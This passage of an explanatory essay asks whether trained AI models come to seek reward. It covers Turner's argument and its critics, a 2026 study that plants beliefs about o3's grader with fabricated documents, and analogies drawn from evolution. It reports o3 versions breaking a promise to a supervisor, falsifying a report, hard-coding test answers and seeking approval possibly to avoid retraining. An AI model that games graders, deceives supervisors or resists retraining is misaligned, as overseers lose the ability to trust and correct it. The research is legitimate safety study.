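That would be a problem for Nozick's claim about reality, but it wouldn't answer the objection to inferential hedonism. A person who wanted only pleasure would choose the machine whether they started inside or outside it. Someone who stays out to keep their present life is giving up pleasure for something else, unless they doubt that the machine would work. Still, what people say about an imaginary machine is weak evidence of what they would do with a real one.

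Turner allows that people care about pleasure. He guesses that if they had to choose between eating pizza without the pleasure and having the pleasure without the pizza, most would choose the pleasure unless they were really hungry. He expects generally intelligent agents to be similar, with some interest in reward but stronger interests in other things.

### Agents that plan, and agents that have read about graders

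Turner's argument doesn't apply to an agent built to search for the plan with the most predicted reward. If such an agent predicts that pressing its own reward button will yield the most reward, it will press the button at the first chance, whereas an agent that acts from habit would have to press it by accident before it could learn to. Turner agrees that the idealized reward-maximizers of theory would seize their reward, but he doubts that real training produces anything like them.

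The essayist Gwern disagrees. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question posted on a discussion forum, reports his view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle how broad. Part of the disagreement is over whether the target belongs to the training algorithm or to the network it produces. Engineers design the algorithm to increase reward, but the network may aim at something else. Turner suspects that the important factor is how much of an agent's thinking consists of searching through plans when it acts.

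*two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* points out that people keep learning from feedback while they pursue their goals, but a program whose training has ended pursues its goals without learning further. Such a program may get no reward once it is in use, so if it still tries to please a grader, it must have acquired that aim in training.

Language models create a further difficulty for Turner's argument. In 2022 he asked why an agent early in training would think "this will bring reward" any more than "this will make the wall blue". But a language model reads about rewards, tests and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so it can think about reward from the start, and training can strengthen those thoughts. In 2025 Turner wrote that he hadn't understood this at the time, and that experiments would have to settle the question.

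He still denies that ordinary reward hacking refutes his view, because a model that writes the expected answers into its code to pass a test may not be seeking the reward itself.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

When a grader rewards exactly what users want, a model that aims to please the grader behaves just like one that aims to please the users. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research separated the two by changing what models believed. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

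Researchers generated thousands of fake news articles, memos, academic papers and other documents stating that OpenAI's automatic grader favored one style of code and that users favored the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy then wrote code in the style its documents said the grader favored, the model was following the grader's preference over the users'.

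Describing only the grader's preference would not have worked, because a model might conclude that users like the same style and adopt it for their sake. But when the prompt states the preferences, models can recognize the test. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

The researchers first tried the method on three models, each trained to please a different party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method correctly identified which party each model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it did so for the grader and leadership models, but the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The researchers attribute this to that model's training, not to the method. If the method does exaggerate how much models favor graders, it probably does so at every stage of training,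 so a change between stages is better evidence than the level at any one stage.

They then took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run, which was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They made 36 retrained copies of each version, covering three questions of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the others. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the results changed much less between versions, which makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at absorbing the documents.

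The largest reported effect was on honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
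|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the grader was supposed to reward finishing, the odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high for the early version and about 68 times as high for the late version. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report.

The late version already broke its promise at about the same 87 percent rate before it saw any of the documents, so believing that the grader rewards finishing didn't make it less honest. Believing that the grader rewards honesty made it far more honest, which suggests that the honesty might disappear if its belief about the grader changed.

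Other evidence supports this. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late versions both reasoned openly about the grader in roughly 30 percent of runs. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward in training. The representation therefore played a part in the model's choices.

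The results have limits. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks and mixed on the other two. All the versions came from one training run, and none was the o3 that OpenAI released, which had also been through safety training. The definition of reward-seeking covers both models that want the grader's approval for its own sake and models that seek it to protect some other goal, perhaps by avoiding retraining. The two kinds would behave very differently from each other if they believed nobody was grading them.

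Training a model to cheat seems to increase reward-seeking too. The researchers tested two models that others had trained to exploit flaws in their tests. The one based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The one based on Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

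In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) used the same method to try to repeat the main finding on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, so it may have missed a small effect. Olmo's training may also have been too short or too narrow to produce one. Still, the result suggests that training a language model with rewards doesn't automatically make it seek reward.

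### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, tries to explain why some traits become more common as a model trains. It introduces a framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, that quantifies the training pressures behind such changes.

Variety in the training tasks may push an agent toward reward-seeking, because a strategy that works in many environments can improve with practice in all of them. Suppose a company divides 10,000 practice attempts equally among its training environments. A local trick, such as a shortcut for one kind of puzzle, improves only with practice in its own environment. A general habit, such as working out what the grader will check, also improves with practice elsewhere, with each attempt in another environment helping a tenth as much as an attempt in the same one.

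| Environments | Practice for each local trick | Practice for the general habit in each environment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,090 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,009 |

The general habit has no advantage when there is only one environment, but with a thousand it gets about a hundred times as much practice as any local trick. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that every attempt exercises both the general habit and a local trick. The fixed budget matters because with unlimited practice the model could also master all the local tricks.

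A toy model called *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely even without a fixed budget. In each attempt, an agent either reasons about its reward or relies on a task-specific skill. Both approaches can eventually reach a perfect score. The agent uses the higher-scoring approach more often, and the more it uses an approach, the faster that approach improves, so a small early lead can grow.

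In a single environment, reward-seeking can win out over the local skill if it scores better from the start and the local skill doesn't improve too quickly. It can also win if the two score equally at first and reward-seeking improves much faster. Adding environments favors reward-seeking as long as it carries over between them at least as well as the local skills do. In the simulations, reward-seeking could win even if it was very rare at first, but the rarer it was, the more environments this took.

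The toy model assumes that reasoning about reward improves an agent's score on average, which may be false for many tasks. It also assumes that getting better at the task itself doesn't help an agent that is reasoning about reward. The author calls some of these assumptions strong and unrealistic, and proposes testing them on small language models.

Even if the assumptions hold, a variety of environments favors general strategies, and reward-seeking is only one of them. A reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic is also useful in many environments. Trying to do what the user asked is too. A model that tries to please graders and one that tries to serve users get the same reward whenever the grader is right, so variety alone doesn't favor the grader-pleaser. Training favors it only in tasks where the grader rewards something the user didn't want.

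Developers can therefore work on the graders as well as the range of tasks. They can also use inoculation prompting, where the training instructions permit a shortcut that the grader would reward, so a model that takes it isn't disobeying. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motives that training can favor about equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise, partly because of this technique.

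### When each side is right

Turner's argument works best for an agent that learns habits from feedback, begins with no concept of reward, and trains on tasks where reward always comes with the same conspicuous result. The trash-collecting robot fits this description, and a person who has never tried the electrode roughly fits it too. His critics are right about an agent that ranks its plans by predicted reward and can predict what pressing its reward button would do.

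Today's language models learn about graders before their reinforcement learning starts, and then train on many tasks with imperfect graders. So the critics' case is stronger for these models than for the agents Turner had in mind in 2022. The o3 results suggest that such training can make a model aim more at satisfying its grader, though the failed replication on Olmo suggests that it doesn't always do so.

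But pleasing a grader is different from wireheading. The late version of o3 broke its promise in order to finish real work that the grader was supposed to reward. Reward-seeking would be harder to mistake for diligence in Turner's own test, because the model would have to choose between a high reward for leaving work undone and finishing the work for no reward.

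## What human evolution shows about training AI

OpenAI trained o3 to make it more capable, and during that training the model came to side more with its grader. Some writers on AI risk think developers should expect surprises like this. They point out that natural selection has already produced one highly intelligent species, humans, and that humans don't want what selection favored.

### The argument

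The argument runs as follows.

1. Natural selection kept the genes that helped their carriers leave descendants.
2. It produced people who want sweet food, sex, company and safety. Hardly anyone wants to spread as many copies of their genes as possible.
3. For most of human history, getting those things and leaving descendants went together.
4. People then invented sweeteners and better contraception, which gave them what they wanted without helping their genes, and they were happy to use them.
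5. Developers train an AI by keeping the changes that raise its score. The AI may come to want something that merely went along with the score in training, and may go on pursuing it when new ways of getting it no longer serve the developers.

The psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides called animals "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximizers. Animals act on feelings such as hunger, fear and lust, whereas a fitness-maximizer would work out how many descendants each action was likely to bring.

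*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the argument a technical vocabulary. It calls a system an optimizer if the system searches through possibilities for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did all the searching. Training is an optimizer, since it searches for better settings of a network. If the network it finds also searches in this way, say through possible plans, it is a second optimizer with its own objective. The paper calls such a network a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word for "below". Making its objective match the training objective is the *inner alignment* problem.

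Their example works like Turner's red goal. An agent learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors, it might go to other red things instead, just as skilfully.

In the analogy, natural selection corresponds to training, and human brains are the mesa-optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues call it "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they don't expect it to hold up under close scrutiny. One example can show that selecting for one thing may produce a mind that wants another, but it can't show how often that happens.

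Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a much stronger conclusion in Chapter 4 of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". Soares explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking that enjoying sugary and fatty food led our ancestors to eat healthily. New technology then gave us Oreos and Doritos, and a small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them became a large one. He thinks the helpfulness of today's AIs probably won't carry over either.

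In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases the book as arguing that because it would have been very hard to foresee that humans would like ice cream or sucralose, we can't foresee what an AI will want once it is powerful enough to kill us.

An AI's goals could differ from its training target and still be predictable. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI, the optimist argues that aliens watching early humans could have guessed that civilized ones would care about sex, sugar and fun. That seems right, at least for sugar, but the aliens would have had to study what people enjoyed as well as what selection favored. Developers would need similarly good evidence about their model's goals.

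### What corresponds to training

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the analogy compares the wrong things. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's), he compares the human genome to the code that engineers write, a person's lifetime of learning to training, an adult to the trained model, and natural selection to the engineers.

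He gives a practical reason to expect this. Automated search works well for programs that take little computing power to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognizes trucks. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on fairly simple principles, and a single trial can take weeks on a supercomputer, so an evolution-like search through millions of algorithms would be hopeless. People designed every well-known learning algorithm themselves.

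If Byrnes is right, shaping goals was much harder for natural selection than it is for developers. Natural selection could act only on genes, which set up a brain's rewards and its way of learning, and each brain then had to learn its goals from scratch. *The evolution argument sucks*, a critique from 2026, concludes that the human case might show that developers can't set an AI's goals just by choosing the network's layout and a few settings. But no developer is trying to do that, since they adjust the trained network itself.

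The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* answers that engineers design less than Byrnes supposes. They write a general method for improving a network, and the method builds a program that nobody fully understands. This fairly describes large language models, which can pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt, though no engineer wrote that ability into them. Byrnes grants that GPT-3 learns in a sense, but he doubts that this kind of learning is enough for general intelligence.

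Byrnes sees very difficult inner alignment problems whether AI training resembles evolution or lifetime learning, and says he has no idea which would be easier. Lifetime learning also leaves a gap between reward and goals, as with the person who has learned to love her dog and doesn't want an electrode. Still, her goals stayed close to things that had rewarded her. That gap is less alarming than the one between evolution's selection for gene frequency and people's desire for ice cream.

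### Ice cream and the pill

Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, objects that the argument treats ancestral life as people's training and modern life as the test. He points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that nobody alive today learned anything in the ancestral environment, because everyone starts learning at birth, from the rewards around them. On his account, ancient and modern people are like two copies of the same untrained network, one then trained on fruit and game and the other on ice cream, so they naturally like different things. When a company releases a trained AI, by contrast, a single network meets new situations.

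Pope concluded in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that developers should avoid rewarding AIs for bad actions. One reader asked whether this amounted to telling developers to use the right reward function. Another thought that an AI never rewarded for a bad action in training might still find one later that nobody had tested, as people found ice cream.

Pope has a good answer for ice cream. People acquire a taste for it by eating it and enjoying it, and a network that has stopped training can't acquire a taste that way. Contraception is a harder case for him. American regulators approved the pill as a contraceptive in 1960, and within five years millions of women were taking it, nearly all of whom had grown up without it. They didn't have to learn a new goal first, because they already wanted sex and wanted fewer children than it would otherwise bring. So people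 whose minds had formed in one environment used a new option in a way that lowered their fitness, much as the original argument describes.

These women's goals had not changed, though. Fitness had never been one of them, and a researcher who asked the women in 1955 how many children they wanted could have predicted much of what followed. Developers can likewise question and test an AI before they release it, although an AI might have reasons to give a false answer.

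Pope also argues that natural selection is far slower than learning within a lifetime. If a brain makes two small changes a second for 20 years, it takes about 1.2 billion steps of learning for every step of natural selection. For most animals, nearly all of this learning is lost at death. If human culture preserved even one part in 10,000, it would accumulate knowledge about 100,000 times faster than genes do. Pope thinks this difference in speed explains why human abilities advanced so quickly, and that AI training has no similar gap to exploit, because developers already put most of their computing power into training one large model instead of searching through many short-lived ones.

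Pope is arguing against the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI's abilities will suddenly leap forward without its good behavior keeping up. He compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because they have land mines for hubcaps, and argues that other carmakers have nothing to learn from it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, replied in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that if a known and different mechanism were enough to dismiss a comparison, we would have to throw out most comparisons with the past. Pope does show that the leap in human abilities is poor evidence for that kind of leap in AI. He accepts that AI could still advance very fast for other reasons, such as AIs doing AI research.

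Pope adds that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could never favor people for caring about it. According to a reader's summary of *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a modern AI is exposed to human values throughout its training. This is one of the strongest differences between the two cases, but it doesn't settle the matter, because understanding a goal isn't the same as adopting it. Biologists understand fitness well, but they don't have more children as a result. A language model that has read about human values has also read about graders, and it could adopt the goal of getting their approval instead.

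### Breeding hens

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues, in reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, that training a model for a particular task is more like breeding animals than like natural selection. Gradient descent is the usual method for adjusting a network. A breeder has a goal, watches the results and can adjust the breeding. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* notes that people have bred loyal dogs and meaty livestock, and expects that dogs also bred for intelligence would stay roughly loyal.

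Selective breeding can also go wrong. Farmers who bred from the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop got bullies, because a hen can outperform her neighbors by making them lay less. When the geneticist William Muir instead selected whole cages by their total output, fewer hens died and they laid more eggs. The breeders had been rewarding the wrong trait, but they could see the injured hens and change how they selected.

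Developers can also supervise in far more detail than a breeder can. Natural selection provides feedback only through which genes become more common, while a language model trains on billions of examples of what to write next. The dialogue's pessimist replies that companies then train the model further with reinforcement learning, which selects for whatever seems good to the people or programs judging it. The result therefore depends heavily on how closely the judges look.

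| | Natural selection | AI training | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What selection acts on | Genes, which build a brain that must learn its goals afresh | The network that will do the work, including what it has learned | Poor |
| How often correction comes | Once a generation | After each batch of examples, until training stops | Poor during training, closer after release |
| Foresight about new environments | None | Developers can imagine and test some, but will miss others | Partial |
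| Who can revise the reward | No one; it changes by mutation and selection | Developers, if they notice a fault and still control the system | Poor, unless they lose control |
| Whether the learner can understand the target | No ancestor could | A language model has read a great deal about what people want | Poor |
| Whether good results reveal the learner's goal | No | No | Good |

The last row is the part of the argument that holds up best, and it hardly depends on evolution, which is one example of a more general problem. As one reader of *The evolution argument sucks* argued, you can't tell from a good training score how a system got it, so you can't be sure what the system will do in new conditions.

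The critique says it is time to drop the illustration. In 2005, evolution may have been among the best evidence available about how AIs would turn out, but researchers can now train models and observe the results. Similarly, someone estimating the casualties of a particular war would use reports from the front, if they had them, rather than the average for all wars. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* also argues that Yudkowsky and Soares offer an analogy in place of evidence. Experiments such as those on reward-seeking in o3 are better evidence about today's models, but they are weaker evidence about the systems the book discusses, which can do things no model has yet done.

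### Whether humans are a success

Jacob Cannell thinks the human case is reassuring. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he measures evolution's success by the number of copies of human genes, and estimates that humans score more than 10,000 times higher than a typical great ape species. He argues that if intelligent species usually lost interest in reproducing, we might have found the ruins of cities built by other animals that died out. He adds that some people want something close to fitness, such as nobles in the past who talked about their bloodlines.

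A reader objected that selection doesn't favor genes for being numerous, only for becoming more common than their rivals. If a gene gives its carriers slightly more young than their neighbors, but each carrier slightly reduces the number of young that everyone has, the gene will spread even as the species shrinks. Cannell replied that a gene that took over a species and wiped it out would be an odd sort of success, and that his argument depends only on the claim that humans haven't failed.

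The reader is right that fitness belongs to individuals, so a rich couple who stop at one child have given up a lot of it, no matter how large the population is. But Cannell is right that the gap between human wants and fitness hasn't been disastrous for human genes so far. People still want to stay alive and keep their children alive, and technology has helped them do both.

Falling birth rates make "so far" important. Another reader gave the world's fertility rate as 2.3 children per woman, slightly above the 2.1 or so that keeps a population level, and many countries are now well below 2.1. If the world's rate fell to 1.4, each generation would be two-thirds the size of the last. The population would shrink by Cannell's factor of 10,000 in about 23 generations, or nearly 600 years.

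Selection would probably act before then. Suppose 1 percent of people belong to groups that want large families, and each generation these groups double in size while the rest of the population shrinks by a third. After five generations, the groups would make up 71 percent of the population. This assumes that their children also want large families, whether because of genes or upbringing, but many children leave such groups. Culture can also change faster than genes, so genes may continue to lag behind.

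An AI that served people no better than people serve their genes would be little comfort. A low birth rate can correct itself over centuries because some families always have more children than others, but people would not want to wait that long for their AI's goals to correct themselves.

### How genes steer brains

Genes can't see or plan, and they change only over generations, yet they build brains that mostly act in ways that spread those genes. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller compares this to people trying to direct an AI much smarter than themselves, and he suggests studying how genes do it.

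He cites a 1991 simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman, in which creatures lived among food, obstacles and predators and received no outside signal of what was good. Each creature inherited one network that chose its actions and could learn, and another, fixed for life, that rated how well the creature was doing. At first the ratings were poor. A creature might find running at predators rewarding, and learning would make it better at this until a predator ate it. After many generations of such deaths, the ratings improved, and learning then made the creatures good at surviving.

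Animals have many separate drives, for food, mates, safety and so on, instead of one general drive for fitness. Miller thinks a single drive would be too slow to learn from, too easily damaged by mutations, and too easy for other animals, or the animal itself, to exploit. He therefore doubts that one master goal will make an AI behave well. He suggests, for example, treating a household robot's protection of children as a separate problem from sharing electricity fairly.

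Miller's other lesson is caution, because the animals alive today descend from the few successes among an enormous number of failures. A reader replied that evolution solves every problem this way, even those an engineer would find easy, so the failures don't show that the problem is hard. The reader is right, but Miller can still argue that developers of a very dangerous AI would not get many attempts, and that evolution offers no example of success without many attempts.

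### Whether to copy human values at all

Human values came partly from evolution, which also gave us our taste for sugar, yet most of this debate assumes that an AI should end up with those values. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) ask what this origin implies for value alignment.

In a version of an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have good reason to hold it. A debunking argument treats moral beliefs in the same way. Natural selection shaped them, and it favored beliefs that helped people leave descendants, whether or not those beliefs were true. Some philosophers apply this argument to all of morality, and others only to particular values, such as the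 belief that human suffering matters more than that of other animals.

These arguments are very controversial, and Dale and Saad don't rely on them being sound. But if even one deserves to be taken seriously, it might change which values we should give an AI. An AI might also find one of them persuasive after its release and change its own values. Hiding the arguments from it would probably fail, because the premises are scattered through ordinary writing about biology and ethics. Training it to accept the good ones is also risky, because an AI that learned to reject favoritism toward one's own species as a relic of tribal life might go on to reject the special concern people have for friends and family.

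Dale and Saad think an AI should err toward changing its values too little, since people can correct a stubborn AI later but may not survive a badly mistaken one. They propose a parliament of AIs with very different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. As a test, they suggest giving three copies of GPT-4 different moral theories and made-up evidence that debunks the belief that early death is bad. The copies then vote on whether to kill a person for a slightly larger budget. The design passes if at least one votes no.

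The safety of this arrangement depends on how independent the members are. If each has a 10 percent chance of being misled by a bad argument, and their errors are unrelated, all three will be misled once in 1,000 times. If a shared flaw misleads all of them in 5 percent of cases, the parliament will fail at least 50 times as often. Three copies of one model could easily share such a flaw because they have learned from the same text. Dale and Saad also accept that a parliament that does nothing when its members disagree is unsuited to tasks such as driving on a highway, where doing nothing can kill people.
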